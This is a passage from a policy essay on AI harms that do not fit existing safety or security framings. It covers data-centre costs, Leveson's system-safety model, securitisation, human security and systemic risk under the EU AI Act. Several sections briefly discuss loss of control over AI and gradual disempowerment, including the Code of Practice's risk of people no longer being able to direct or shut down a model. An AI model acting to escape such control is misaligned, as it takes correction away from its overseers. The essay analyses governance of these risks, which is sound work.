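If the data centre had to cover the whole cost of its upgrades and guarantee payment even if it left, the other customers would pay no more than 10 cents. The new federal law has a similar aim. The Senate's version applied to data centres above 20 MW and protected other customers if projects failed. Legal 500's *BAAJA Blast Part 3* (2026), which describes an earlier draft, calls the principle "cost causation", meaning that whoever creates a cost should pay it. This approach deals with grid costs that appear on a bill, but it doesn't compensate anyone for noise, a falling water table or exhaust from gas turbines.

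Local people can suffer these harms under either framing. A company could meet a carbon target under market-based accounting by buying wind power from another state while gas turbines run beside its campus. Under the energy security framing, neighbours may also be less able to object. The new federal law could leave some communities with fewer ways to stop a project. The Texas audit included questions about noise and traffic, but companies could keep their answers private.

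Some of the benefits are local too, though people disagree about their size. At a large campus in Abilene, Texas, representatives of the software company Oracle promised 1,000 long-term jobs, while Kern cites a newspaper's figure of about 100 people to run it. The city's sales tax revenue was 34% higher than a year earlier, and rents had risen by nearly 50%. A landlord could profit from the higher rents while a tenant with no connection to the campus has to move. Taxpayers elsewhere in the state contribute too, as IBTimes UK's *Texas 'AI Epicentre' Pauses Data Center Connections* reports that tax breaks for data centres could cost Texas up to $3.2 billion in sales tax over two years.

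### Energy that AI could save

AI might also reduce energy use elsewhere, by running factories more efficiently or spotting faults on the grid before they cause outages. The IEA estimates that well-documented uses of AI could save more than 13 exajoules a year by 2035, or 3% of the world's final energy consumption. That is nearly four times the 950 TWh (3.4 exajoules) of electricity the IEA expects all data centres to use in 2030. If these savings happened, AI could plausibly save more energy than it uses.

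The estimate describes what is possible if companies and governments remove the barriers to wider use of AI, whereas data centres are already using more electricity each year. Energy companies told the IEA that a lack of digital skills was their biggest obstacle to adopting AI. Developers also need open data to build tools for the grid, but open data policies cover only 10% of the world's electricity consumption.

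The savings also don't depend on every other use of AI. A government could support a small, narrow program that adjusts a factory's boilers without also encouraging more AI-generated video. And if AI makes economies grow faster, people will use more energy for other things. The IEA estimates that this could raise global energy demand by 1–4% in 2035, which might cancel most or all of a 3% saving. It also finds that energy policies and technologies affect demand far more than AI-driven growth would.

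## Whether a wider meaning of safety or security would cover these harms

The term "energy security" already uses "security" for a problem that can arise without an adversary. Governments could broaden the meanings of both "safety" and "security" so that safety and security institutions also dealt with lost jobs and concentrated power. "Safety" could mean preventing any loss that people find unacceptable, and "national security" could include the health of the economy. Governments could also protect the security of people as well as states, an approach called human security.

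A wider meaning has to cover the five harms but exclude some others, because an institute responsible for every bad effect of AI would struggle to decide what to work on. It should also point towards remedies that suit the harm.

### Safety as a problem of control

Engineers have traditionally attributed accidents to broken parts or human error. *A powerful new approach to loss prevention* (Leveson, 2026) argues that this misses a growing number of losses in which every part works as designed. When software contributes to an accident, it has usually done what its developers intended in a setting where that was dangerous, rather than broken down as a valve does.

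Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, therefore treats safety as a problem of control. A controller, either a person or a program, has to keep something, such as the pressure in a reactor, within limits. The controller acts on an estimate of the current pressure and corrects that estimate with feedback from sensors. Control can fail if the feedback is misleading, or if the controller misinterprets it or lacks the power to act. Managers control operators in a similar way, regulators control managers, and a legislature controls regulators. Leveson calls this model STAMP, short for System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes.

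In STAMP, risk depends on how well the controls can enforce the limits, rather than on the probability that a part will fail. This suits harms such as gradual disempowerment, whose probability nobody can reliably estimate, but an analyst can still find out whether anyone in a tax office can overrule the office's AI model.

Leveson's 2012 book, *Engineering a Safer World*, defines an accident as an undesired or unplanned event that results in a loss. A loss can be anything the people with a stake in the system find unacceptable. The designers of a spacecraft for studying an icy moon counted contaminating the moon with microbes from Earth as an accident, along with failing to collect the scientific data.

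The book's analysis of American drug safety comes closest to the harms in the "neither" cell. Its control structure includes Congress, the Food and Drug Administration, drug companies, scientific journals, insurers, doctors and patients. Everyone appears to mean well and does their best under the existing incentives, but together they don't produce what society needs. One of the hazards is that patients can't afford a drug that works. Leveson treats this as a safety problem, even though no drug has failed and nobody has attacked anyone. She also notes that both prescribing and withholding a drug carry risks. Governments that consider slowing AI down to protect jobs face a similar choice.

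The table applies Leveson's steps to one of her examples, a chemical plant, and to accountants in an imaginary country. The country needs 40,000 experienced accountants, who each work for 40 years, so 1,000 retire every year. One trainee in five drops out, so firms must hire 1,250 beginners a year to replace the retirees.

| | Chemical plant | Accountancy |
|---|---|---|
| **Loss** | People near the plant die | The country runs short of people who can check a model's tax returns |
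| **Hazard** | Toxic gas escapes | Firms train too few beginners to replace those who retire |
| **Limit to enforce** | The plant must contain the gas | Firms must together train at least 1,250 beginners a year |
| **Feedback** | Gas and pressure sensors | A national register of trainees |
| **Means of control** | Operators, inspectors, zoning laws | A levy on firms that train nobody, paid to firms that do |

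Leveson advises against defining a hazard as something a system must do to serve its purpose, so the hazard in the accountancy column is not "a model does junior accountants' work". Aircraft can collide only if they are in the air, but air traffic control can't keep them all on the ground, so its hazard is two aircraft flying too close together. Similarly, a government could let firms use the accounting model and monitor the number of trainees.

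Leveson also argues that nobody can find a system's hazards by examining its parts alone. An automatic door that opens on request is safe in a burning building but dangerous on a moving train. By the same reasoning, examining each of the five employers alone would not reveal the hazard of their sharing one hiring model.

Several researchers have applied these ideas to AI. *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (2022) counts the people and institutions around an AI model as parts of the system, an approach researchers call sociotechnical. In *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026), Kroll, Smart and colleagues list lost jobs among the harms of AI systems. They argue that benchmarks for fairness, safety or alignment test only a component, so a good score doesn't establish that the whole system is safe.

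In 2023, Laura Weidinger and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed evaluating AI at three levels: what a model can do, what happens when people use it, and how it affects society once it is widely used. For the accounting model, evaluators might check how accurate its tax returns are, whether accountants who use it still catch planted errors, and whether firms still train beginners. Developers could do the first test before release, but the last would need data from thousands of firms over several years.

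### Who decides what counts as a loss

Leveson's method starts with people agreeing on which losses to prevent. Peter Ladkin, who has examined her definitions, notes that systems science can't settle this, so we have to decide. People usually agree about deaths, injuries and damaged property, but much less about jobs and market power.

Suppose AI makes accountants so productive that the imaginary country needs only 16,000 of them. Firms can then replace everyone who retires by training 500 beginners a year. The system is safe if the loss to prevent is a shortage of accountants, but unsafe if it is young people's loss of a career, because 750 fewer of them can enter the profession each year. Similarly, customers may see one company's market dominance as a loss, while its shareholders see it as a fair reward for a better product.

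According to *Engineering a Safer World*, the customer usually decides what counts as an accident, and occasionally the government does. The accounting model's customers are the partners who want to cut costs. Lazar and Nelson (2023) raise the same problem in their title, *AI safety on whose terms?* At the time, AI companies were reportedly investing in safety research while cutting the teams that dealt with harms from existing products. Lazar and Nelson argued that AI safety's mainly technical agenda was inadequate and that only a sociotechnical approach could limit the dangers.

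People who share this approach still disagree about its scope. Kroll and colleagues reject questions about risk from hypothetical future AI, especially when they distract from systems already in use. That would exclude much of the argument about gradual disempowerment. But *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) uses Leveson's model to study loss of control over AI, and describes how gradual deterioration in the controls can eventually lead to it. *Research Agenda for Sociotechnical Approaches to AI Safety* gives more reason to hope for agreement, since it finds significant overlap in the outcomes that different groups want from AI.

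Another difficulty is that a wider definition of safety would pass most of the work to governments. Leveson recommends drawing a system's boundary around the conditions that its designer can influence. The designers of a chemical plant can stop gas escaping, but they can't control the wind or stop people from building houses nearby, which a local government can control through zoning. Similarly, AI developers have little control over hiring, training or unemployment benefits. A safety institute staffed by machine-learning engineers could test the accounting model but couldn't collect a levy from accounting firms.

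Even the people around an existing system may find its control structure hard to follow. *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (2026) used STAMP to map the governance of a system called Avola, starting from an algorithm register, a public list of the algorithms an authority uses. It reports that many people still struggle to understand the information in such registers. An entire labour market would be far harder to map than one system.

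Treating the harms as problems of control also distorts two of them. A hierarchy of controls needs someone at the top, and where power is concentrated, that person may be the danger. If a president uses AI to escape the legislature's oversight, better control over the officials below him could make things worse. And if safety included the truth of what people believe, somebody would have to decide which beliefs to limit. A government could avoid much of this problem by protecting the means of checking claims, for instance by funding local reporting or requiring staff to practise without AI.

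Some definitions of AI safety are wider still. *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) proposes that the field include all efforts to prevent or mitigate harm from AI and judge each on its merits. In 2023, Kamala Harris, then US vice president, called for policy to address "the full spectrum of AI risk", including threats to individuals, communities and institutions (Chen, 2023, *The Siren Song of "AI Safety"*). These definitions cover all five harms, but they also cover almost everything else that AI could make worse.

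The Center for AI Policy thinks Britain renamed its institute partly because "AI safety" had, for some people, come to include emotional harm, a highly partisan issue. The renamed institute explicitly left bias and freedom of speech out of its work. This is one organisation's interpretation, but it suggests that an institute could also lose some political support if the meaning of "safety" is widened.

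### National security and the price of urgency

National security traditionally means protecting a state from attack. Governments now also talk about economic security, which usually means dependable supplies of important goods and an advantage over rivals in important technologies. For example, the United States limits chip exports, Chinese investment and visas for Chinese AI researchers. Economic security covers one part of the problem of concentrated power, a country's dependence on foreign suppliers of chips and models.

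*From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities* (2026) applies to AI the theory of securitisation, which Buzan, Wæver and de Wilde set out in 1998. They argued that security is not an objective condition, and that an issue becomes a security issue when someone successfully presents it as an existential threat that requires extraordinary measures. *High vs. Low AGI* (2025) adds that the speaker needs an audience, such as the public or a legislature, that accepts the claim and tolerates the measures.

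Suppose a labour minister wants money to train accountants. She would normally have to compete with hospitals and schools for it, publish her evidence and answer critics in parliament, which might take two years. If she instead persuades the cabinet that the country couldn't collect taxes in a crisis without human accountants, she might have the money within a month. President Trump's executive order on data centres used national security in a similar way.

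The speed comes partly from leaving out steps that improve decisions. *High vs. Low AGI* notes that security agencies can classify information and restrict who takes part. If a government had classified its data on junior hiring, independent economists could not have tested whether remote work explained part of the fall. Secrecy can still be justified when an enemy could use the information, as with the weights of a dangerous model, but an enemy could not use statistics on trainee accountants to attack a country.

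A security framing also encourages people to look for an enemy. Few harms in the "neither" cell have one, so people focus on whichever part of the problem involves a foreign country. A government worried about the decline of shared knowledge might pursue foreign propaganda and ignore the closure of local newspapers.

People also have less room to disagree when survival seems to be at stake. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) argues that when policymakers equate leadership in AI with national security, they turn choices with several legitimate answers into a question of whether the nation will survive. Companies can then use the same argument against regulation. In 2025 Amazon told the US government that technological dynamism and open markets would best serve the country's economic and national security interests. Amazon may be right, but it also has a commercial interest, because it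 sells the computing power that AI developers need.

Securitisation varies by country. *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities* finds that China's government treats threats from AI as challenges to social stability and national development, and responds with comprehensive, state-led regulation. Under that approach, mass unemployment could count as a security problem even without a foreign enemy. But a government can also keep order by suppressing protests, which doesn't help people who have lost their jobs.

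Harms that people know from everyday life may also be hard to securitise. *High vs. Low AGI* predicts that abstract threats are easier to present as existential, because people have no experience of their own to set against the claim. An office worker who uses a chatbot every day may not believe that it endangers the nation, even if her firm has stopped hiring beginners. This theoretical prediction needs testing, but it suggests that a wider meaning of national security would still favour dramatic dangers over slow ones.

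Concentrated power at home fits this framing worst. A government that sees its largest AI companies as national assets has a reason to protect them from competitors and to work with them in secret. Those companies and the executive branch would then gain power, and fewer outsiders could see how they used it.

### Human security

The UN Development Programme (UNDP) made human security prominent in the 1990s. Its *Human Development Report 1994* (1994) proposed a concept of security based on people and development instead of territory and arms. *Human Development Report 2014* (2014) quotes the original definition, which covers both safety from constant threats such as hunger, disease, crime and repression, and protection from "sudden and hurtful disruptions" in daily life, including at work.

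The idea is older than the term. In 1945 the US secretary of state told his government that the new United Nations could not make the world safe from war if people had no security in their homes and jobs. The 1994 report divided human security into seven dimensions:

- economic security, an assured basic income, usually from work or, as a last resort, from public support;
- food security, physical and economic access to enough food;
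- health security, protection from disease and access to care;
- environmental security, including clean air, safe water and usable land;
- personal security, protection from physical violence, whether by a state, a criminal or a relative;
- community security, membership of a group that provides identity and practical support;
- political security, life in a society that respects basic human rights.

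A threat to any of these can count even when there is no adversary or technical failure. One of the report's examples is the Bengal famine of 1943, which killed between two and three million people, although the region had 9% more grain per person than in 1941. Wartime spending had pushed up food prices, which people with work in the cities could pay but farm labourers could not. Speculators and panic buyers made the shortage worse, and the colonial government did little to stop it. Much of the harm came from people acting on ordinary incentives in a market that was still working.

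Human security gives "economic security" a different meaning from the one that defence ministries use. By automating its accounting firms before its rivals do, a country might strengthen its economic security in the national sense while depriving its young accountants of economic security in the human sense.

UNDP's 2022 special report *New threats to human security in the Anthropocene* recounts that the UN General Assembly endorsed the concept of human security in 2012, in resolution 66/290. The resolution describes human security as an approach to widespread threats to people's survival, livelihood and dignity. It leaves the main responsibility with governments and states that human security does not involve the use of force. Human security is therefore less likely than national security to bring emergency powers, and probably less likely to bring emergency money.

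The 2022 report found that people felt insecure in almost every country, including the richest. According to the UN library's summary of the report, people with some of the best health, wealth and education were more anxious than ten years earlier. UNDP concludes that measures of well-being alone miss some problems. AI could create a similar gap between measured well-being and how secure people feel if incomes kept rising while people became less sure that anyone would still need their work.

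### Where each of the five harms would go

The seven dimensions fit some of the five harms much better than others.

| Harm | Closest dimension | How well it fits |
|---|---|---|
| **Labour displacement** | Economic | Well, if people lose their income |
| **Environmental damage** | Environmental and health | Well, especially for people who live near data centres |
| **Power concentration** | Political and economic | Partly, once someone uses the power to repress or exploit people |
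| **Epistemic degradation** | Political and community | Badly, apart from censorship and the decline of local cultures |
| **Gradual disempowerment** | Political | Badly, if people keep their rights and incomes |

In the case of labour displacement, human security covers poverty caused by automation better than it covers careers that never begin, even though the original definition mentions jobs. A graduate who lives on generous benefits has an assured basic income, so she is economically secure even if she never gets the career she trained for. The other half of the definition covers "sudden" disruptions to daily life, but someone whom no firm has hired has no working routine to disrupt.

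Environmental damage fits human security better. The concept draws attention to local effects that don't show up in a company's global carbon account, such as those on a family that shares a well with a data centre. It could also cover the concerns on both sides of a dispute over power supply, because a family needs clean air as well as electricity for heating.

The 1994 report discusses political security mostly in terms of repression, torture and control of the press. A ruler's use of AI surveillance to imprison critics would clearly count. It would be harder to include a government's dependence on one company for all its AI if the company had not yet abused its position. People who worry about concentrated power want to prevent such dependence before anyone can exploit it.

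Damage to shared knowledge has no dimension of its own, though some dimensions cover related harms. Press freedom belongs to political security. The report also warned that mass media were weakening traditional languages and cultures, which resembles the worry that AI makes writing more alike. A doctor who misses growths because she has come to rely on software threatens her patients' health security. But none of the seven dimensions covers a society's general ability to establish what is true. An eighth could be added, but critics already think the list is too long.

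Gradual disempowerment can occur without showing up in any of the seven dimensions of human security. In a country where AI did nearly all the work, a friendly government might give everyone food, medical care, clean air and a good income. If the country also had free speech, elections and no crime, everyone would score well on every dimension. But the government would no longer need its people and could later withdraw its support. The 1994 report said that people should be able to take care of themselves and earn their own living. SecureSustain's summary of the 2022 report likewise describes promoting agency, people's ability to act on their own goals, as a social imperative. A measure of human security that included agency could detect this problem, which a list of basic needs would miss.

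### How UNDP and others have applied it to AI

The 2022 report names digital technology as one of four new threats to human security, alongside violent conflict, inequality between groups and strained healthcare systems. According to SecureSustain's summary, the report's chapter on technology covers cyberattacks, the risk that governments violate rights in responding to them, increasing reliance on AI algorithms, and unequal access to technology. Cyberattacks already fit the ordinary security framing. The concept of human security adds to that framing by including reliance on algorithms and unequal access, which can do harm without an attacker.

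UNDP's *Human Security in the Digital Context* also covers benefits, such as early warning systems that have saved millions of lives in natural disasters. It argues that new technologies, from those of the industrial revolution to AI, consistently create winners and losers. This is close to the problem of labour displacement.

*AI for Human Security* (2024), a research brief from the Institute for Ethics in Artificial Intelligence at the Technical University of Munich, connects AI to human security. It argues that traditional ideas of security are in many ways less relevant to people's daily lives now than threats such as extreme weather, violent crime and rights abuses. Digital Watch's *Digital human security 2020 in the age of AI* reports on a conference session whose participants wanted the 1994 concept of human security to include technological threats. They discussed how disinformation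 spreads on social media and how AI worsens the resulting divisions.

This work gives reasons to include AI in human security, but a government acting on them would still need measurements. For labour displacement, it could track the incomes of people who fail to enter an exposed occupation, as well as the number of jobs. For data centres, it could track how many households have unreliable water or can't pay their electricity bills.

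### Is the concept too broad?

The political scientist Roland Paris argued in 2001 that human security was too broad and vague to guide policy. If hunger, crime, pollution and the decline of a language are all threats to security, the concept doesn't help a minister choose between them. AI makes this problem worse because one model can affect jobs, electricity bills and the news at once. A minister with money for one programme could use human security to justify retraining accountants, drilling new wells or supporting local newspapers.

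Taylor Owen replied in 2004 that severity should decide which threats count, whatever their cause. A UN-backed commission had taken a similar approach a year earlier. According to the textbook chapter *Human Security*, the commission wanted to protect people from threats that are both severe ("critical") and widespread ("pervasive").

A threshold makes the concept easier to use. Suppose a country with 50 million adults counts something as a threat if at least 1% of them, or 500,000 people, lose half their income for a year. If AI eliminates 800,000 jobs but most of the workers soon find others at slightly lower pay, the losses don't meet the threshold. They do if 600,000 people stay out of work with little support. AI's measured effects on US employment so far would probably fall below the threshold.

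Under this solution, a government might act too late. Gradual disempowerment might cost nobody any income for twenty years, and by the time the damage was severe, people might no longer have the influence to reverse it. The government could apply the threshold to expected harm, but it would then have to rely on disputed forecasts. Climate policy has the same difficulty, though the physical process is much better understood. For AI, a more practical rule might be to count a threat if it would be severe and waiting would make it much harder to reverse. This rule would include a tax office that had lost all its human experts, but exclude a temporary fall in advertised junior jobs.

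Somebody would also have to choose the threshold. Farmers who depend on a river and engineers who depend on a data centre may disagree about how much water loss is severe. Owen's proposal reduces the number of threats that qualify but, like Leveson's method, it leaves people to agree on what they can't accept.

### What the concept has produced

In 1994, UNDP proposed global taxes, a fund that would use money saved on weapons after the Cold War, and an Economic Security Council alongside the existing Security Council. States never created that council. Koundouri's *A Global Roadmap towards Inclusive Human Security* records a more modest result, the UN Trust Fund for Human Security, set up in 1999. The 2003 commission led by Sadako Ogata and Amartya Sen, the General Assembly's resolution and a series of UN reports also followed.

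This record suggests that calling a problem a "security" issue doesn't by itself bring money and power. National security has armies, intelligence agencies and large budgets behind it. A trust fund might pay to retrain workers in a few districts, but it can't tax an AI company or make a data centre publish its water use. Governments that adopted this wider meaning of security for AI would still need their own ministries to do those things.

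Human security has other uses, though. UN report A/78/665 presents it as a way to find common causes behind problems that seem unrelated, including inequality, climate change and gaps in the digital transformation. An official studying how a new data centre and a new accounting model affected one town might find the same families facing higher rents and fewer jobs for their children. Separate studies of energy and employment could easily miss that overlap.

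### Different words protect different things

A government would respond differently to the same evidence depending on which of the three meanings it chose. Suppose it learns that accounting firms have almost stopped training beginners. An analyst using Leveson's method would look for the missing feedback and control, and might recommend the trainee register and the levy. A security adviser would want enough accountants to keep the tax system running in a crisis, which might be only a few hundred. Someone concerned with human security would ask what had happened to the graduates and whether they had an income. The security adviser's approach could keep the tax system reliable but leave thousands of young people without careers, while the human security approach could support them well and still leave nobody able to check the model.

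System safety is the most useful of the three for gradual disempowerment, because it examines whether people can still correct a system that seems to be working. It also fits the loss of professional skills. Human security fits lost income and local environmental damage. National security is useful for dependence on foreign suppliers, but its secrecy makes it a poor choice for nearly all the other harms here. None of the three deals well with concentrated power within a country, which requires limits on whoever is in charge. Constitutions, courts and competition law have traditionally provided those limits.

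A government could combine these approaches without calling all of them safety or security. It could also use a separate word for these harms, such as "structural" or "systemic", though EU law already uses "systemic" more narrowly. This would let safety and security institutes concentrate on problems their staff know how to solve, and make it harder for a minister to claim that an institute that tests models for bioweapons is also dealing with unemployment.

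A new category has the disadvantage of starting with no budget or staff. Officials might treat it as a place for problems that nobody else wants. It would also group harms that need different expertise, such as job losses and falling water tables. The Center for AI Policy considers debating an AI institute's name a waste of time, as long as the institute works on both misuse and technical failures. This advice makes sense for an institute that tests models, but such an institute could do little for a dismissed junior accountant, whatever it was called.

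## Systemic risk in the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act requires the companies behind the most advanced models to find and reduce "systemic risks". The law ties these risks to the abilities of individual models, so a company could follow the official compliance code carefully and do nothing about lost jobs, even though the code mentions the environment, economic security, democratic processes and concentration of power.

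### From banks to models

The term "systemic risk" comes from finance, where it means the chance that a whole system will break down, rather than one of its parts. Hacker and colleagues trace this meaning to studies of the bank runs of the 1930s, when local bank failures set off failures elsewhere. After the 2008 financial crisis, the EU adopted a similar definition in a 2010 regulation, which describes systemic risk as a risk of disruption in the financial system that could seriously harm the EU's internal market and the real economy.

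Suppose five banks each have $10 million of capital to absorb losses, and each bank after the first has lent $15 million to the one before it. If the first bank fails and repays nothing, the second loses more than its capital and fails too, and so on until all five have failed. If the loans were $8 million each, the second bank would survive and the failures would stop there. An inspector who checked only the fifth bank might think its loan to the fourth was sound until the week the banks failed. To see the danger, she would need to know which banks owed money to which, much as an auditor of hiring software would have to compare five employers' decisions.

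The AI Act's definition, in Article 3(65), works differently. A risk is systemic if it meets three conditions:

- It is specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models, meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models.
- It has a significant impact on the EU market, either because of the models' reach or because of actual or reasonably foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole.
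- It can spread at scale along the value chain, which runs from a model's developer, through companies that build products on the model, to the people who use them.

The AI Act's definition of systemic risk does not require a system to break down. Bank regulators look for anything that could bring down the financial system, whereas the Act focuses on one kind of component, the most advanced models, and the harm their abilities could do. The older meaning survives in the explanatory text before the Act's rules, where Recital 110 gives the example of a chain reaction that could affect an entire city, field of activity or community.

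### Which models count

The duties to deal with systemic risk apply only to certain models. Under *Article 51*, a model qualifies if it has high-impact capabilities, or if the European Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. The Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (single calculations such as a multiplication).

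By a common rule of thumb, training a language model takes about six operations per parameter (an adjustable number in the model) for each token, or fragment of text, it learns from. A model with 100 billion parameters would therefore cross the threshold at about 17 trillion tokens (6 × 10¹¹ × 1.7 × 10¹³ ≈ 10²⁵). Training computation is only a rough guide to a model's ability, but developers can estimate it before training starts.

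A provider, the company that puts a model on the market, can contest the presumption. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) put the burden of proof on the provider, and the provider's duties continue while the Commission decides. The Commission won't accept the argument that good safeguards remove the risk. Hacker and colleagues disagree. They think a model should also have to pose a systemic risk in practice, and a model with near-perfect guardrails might not. The guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the question.

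The Commission could also designate a less advanced model that very many people use. *Recital 111* mentions the number of business and end users as one consideration. If the Commission designated the accounting model on this basis, however, its provider would have to reduce only systemic risks, which by definition are specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models.

According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, providers of models with systemic risk have four additional duties. They must test the model, including by trying to make it misbehave; assess and reduce systemic risks; report serious incidents; and protect the model and its infrastructure from cyberattacks. Of these, the duty to assess and reduce systemic risks could most easily extend beyond safety and security.

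### The Code's two tracks

Providers can show that they comply by following a voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces the part of the Code on systemic risk, along with a statement by the independent experts who led its drafting. The Code's signatories include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral.

On the first track, providers list possible risks under the five headings in the legal definition, from public health to society as a whole. Appendix 1.1 gives examples, including the environment, economic security, democratic processes and concentration of power. Providers then compare each risk with the three legal conditions and consider whether it could develop quickly, set off other risks or be hard to reverse. They keep the risks they judge to be systemic.

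The second track leaves no such choice. Every signatory must assess four specified systemic risks:

- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) attacks or accidents;
- loss of control, when people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model;
- cyber offence, meaning help with large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks;
- harmful manipulation of large populations or of people who make high-stakes decisions.

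The Code's wording covers some of the five harms better than others:

| Harm | Closest wording in the Code | What remains uncertain or uncovered |
|---|---|---|
| **Labour displacement** | Economic security (first track) | Whether this means the security of workers or of whole economies |
| **Epistemic degradation** | False content (first track), harmful manipulation (second track) | Skills that people lose by relying on accurate answers |
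| **Gradual disempowerment** | Democratic processes (first track), loss of control (second track) | A tax office that can shut its model down but can't work without it |
| **Power concentration** | Concentration of power (first track) | Whether a provider would judge its own power fairly |
| **Environmental damage** | The environment (first track) | How much damage is specific to the most advanced models |

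Hacker and colleagues describe the two tracks as a compromise. During the negotiations, some people wanted to concentrate on extreme risks. Others wanted equal concern for risks such as discrimination, which may be more likely now but have costs that are harder for providers to calculate. Hacker and colleagues doubt that providers will give much attention to the risks that only the first track covers.

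Outsiders can't easily check how signatories have used that track. Each signatory must describe its search in a report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, but it has to publish only a summary, and only if publication is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks. The public might therefore never learn that a signatory had removed job losses from its list for a poor reason.

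### Would lost jobs pass the test?

Suppose the accounting model is one of the most advanced, and its provider puts labour displacement on its list. The first condition is that the risk must be specific to high-impact capabilities. Hacker and colleagues find three ways to read "specific":

- The whole category of risk must be new. Labour displacement would fail, because older software also replaced workers.
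- The level of risk must be significantly higher for the most advanced models. Displacement might pass.
- The risk must come from capabilities that the most advanced models have, even if other models have them too. Displacement would pass, because writing text would count as such a capability.

Hacker and colleagues would like a more open definition, but conclude that the second reading best fits the current law. That reading can have a perverse effect if older and cheaper models catch up. The invented figures below show how many jobs a country could expect to lose if its firms used only one kind of model.

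| | Most advanced models | Older and cheaper models | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| **First year** | 50,000 | 10,000 | 40,000 |
| **Third year** | 90,000 | 85,000 | 5,000 |

In the first year, the difference is large enough that displacement could count as a systemic risk. By the third year, the country's expected job losses are far higher, but the risk is hardly specific to the most advanced models any more. Since the best open models are probably only months behind the best closed ones, displacement might not count as a systemic risk for long.

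Lost jobs meet the second condition, a significant impact on the EU market, more easily than some other harms do. Effects on jobs and wages would count even if the condition covered only economic interests. Hacker and colleagues worry that such a narrow reading would leave out damage to dignity or democracy. They prefer a broader reading, in which fundamental rights are part of the legal order that makes the market possible.

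It is harder to show that the impact is significant, because the clearest evidence so far comes from the United States, not the EU. A provider could still rely on "reasonably foreseeable" effects, but economists disagree about what to expect.

The third condition is probably met. A developer might license its model to a software company, which uses it in a tax product sold to thousands of accounting firms, so reliance on the model spreads down the value chain. The job losses then depend on those firms' decisions, but the definition doesn't exclude harms that depend on customers' choices.

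### What a provider could do about displacement

If the provider decided that displacement was a systemic risk, it would have to describe how the harm might happen, estimate its probability and severity, and say how much risk it would accept. The provider must set measurable levels of model capability for the four specified risks, but it may use different criteria for other risks when such levels don't work. For example, it could promise to act if firms that used its model cut junior hiring by 10% more than similar firms did.

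The Code also suggests market analyses, surveys and discussions with people a model may affect. The provider could combine these with its own records of how customers use the model, which outside researchers rarely see. This could produce better evidence about displacement, even if the provider couldn't prevent it.

The Code's remedies are mostly changes to a model or to the company that provides it. Safety measures include filtering the training data, monitoring requests and answers, training the model to refuse some requests, and limiting access at first. Security measures protect the model from theft and unauthorised access.

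The remaining measures concern governance, meaning how the provider manages its own risks. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026; "GPAI" means general-purpose AI) identifies four responsibilities that a provider must assign: overseeing risks, managing them, supporting and monitoring that management, and giving independent assurance that it works. Even if people carried out all four well, accounting firms could still stop hiring beginners.

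Limiting access to a model could slow job displacement, but only if competing providers did the same. The Code also gives providers a reason not to identify displacement as a systemic risk. A signatory that finds a systemic risk unacceptable must take further measures before going ahead, which can include withholding or recalling the model. A provider that knows of no good way to protect jobs would rather conclude that displacement isn't a systemic risk.

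Incident reporting would not help much either. Signatories have two to fifteen days to report a serious incident, depending on its type. The report must give at least approximate start and end dates and describe the chain of events and the model outputs that contributed. A decline in hiring across thousands of firms has no clear starting date, and nobody could trace it to particular outputs.

Environmental damage fits the category better. Hacker and colleagues argue for including it because the most advanced models use disproportionate amounts of energy and water, and because climate damage harms markets. They don't explain how this harm spreads along the value chain, but every product built on an energy-intensive model could add to it. Unlike displacement, providers can also reduce environmental damage directly, by making their models more efficient. But if a small model became so popular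 that it used more electricity in total than the largest one, its footprint might not count as specific to the most advanced models.

Concentration of power may also meet the first condition, because exclusive use of the best models gives a company an advantage that older models can't. But one of the Code's main remedies, limiting access to vetted users, could increase that advantage.

### A broader definition and the Digital Services Act

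Hacker and colleagues want a definition closer to the one used in finance. They look for harm on a large scale, collective harm that exceeds the sum of individual harms, damage that may be irreversible, and connections through which failures can spread. They describe four levels at which AI can create such risks:

- **One model:** many products rely on the same model and share its faults.
- **Several models:** similar models fail together, or AI agents interact badly.
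- **A model and a platform:** an online platform spreads a model's harmful output. Hacker and colleagues' example is Grok, which produced intimate images of people without their consent on the social network X.
- **A model and an institution:** a public body or bank builds AI into its decisions, as when police use predictions that repeat old biases.

The AI Act is best suited to the first level, where one provider can answer for one model. At the second level, five employers might use five models that reject the same good applicants. The Code lists interactions with other AI systems as a source of risk, but none of the five providers could see the other employers' decisions. The tax office that can't work without its model belongs to the fourth level. Testing that model would not show how many human experts the office had left.

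Hacker and colleagues think the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA), which regulates online platforms and search engines, deals with systemic risk better than the AI Act does.

| | Digital Services Act | AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| **Who has the duties** | Platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU | Providers of the most advanced general-purpose models |
| **What counts as systemic risk** | An open list that includes illegal content and harm to fundamental rights, elections and public health | Any risk that meets three conditions |
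| **Must the risk be specific to the most advanced technology?** | No | Yes |
| **Must it have a significant impact on the EU market?** | No | Yes |
| **How the harm spreads** | Among users | Into products built on the model |

In January 2026 the Commission used the DSA to open a formal investigation into X over Grok, as Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) reports. Under the DSA, the Commission doesn't have to show that the risk is specific to the most advanced models, which matters because less advanced image models can also produce fake nude pictures.

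The DSA is less helpful for most of the harms in the "neither" cell. It could cover damage to public debate, and some legal scholars argue that it also covers environmental harm. But it wouldn't apply to a company that sells tax software to accountants, because that company isn't a large online platform. Critics also complain that the DSA has no core definition of systemic risk, which leaves the term's meaning open to political pressure and negotiation with the platforms.

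### The case for a short list

A short list of systemic risks is easier to enforce. To test for cyber offence, evaluators can give a model software with known flaws before release, count how many it exploits, and repeat the test on the next model. No test of a model can measure displacement in this way. If regulators can't check whether a company has met a duty, the company may respond with paperwork that doesn't reduce risk, which some critics call "risk theatre".

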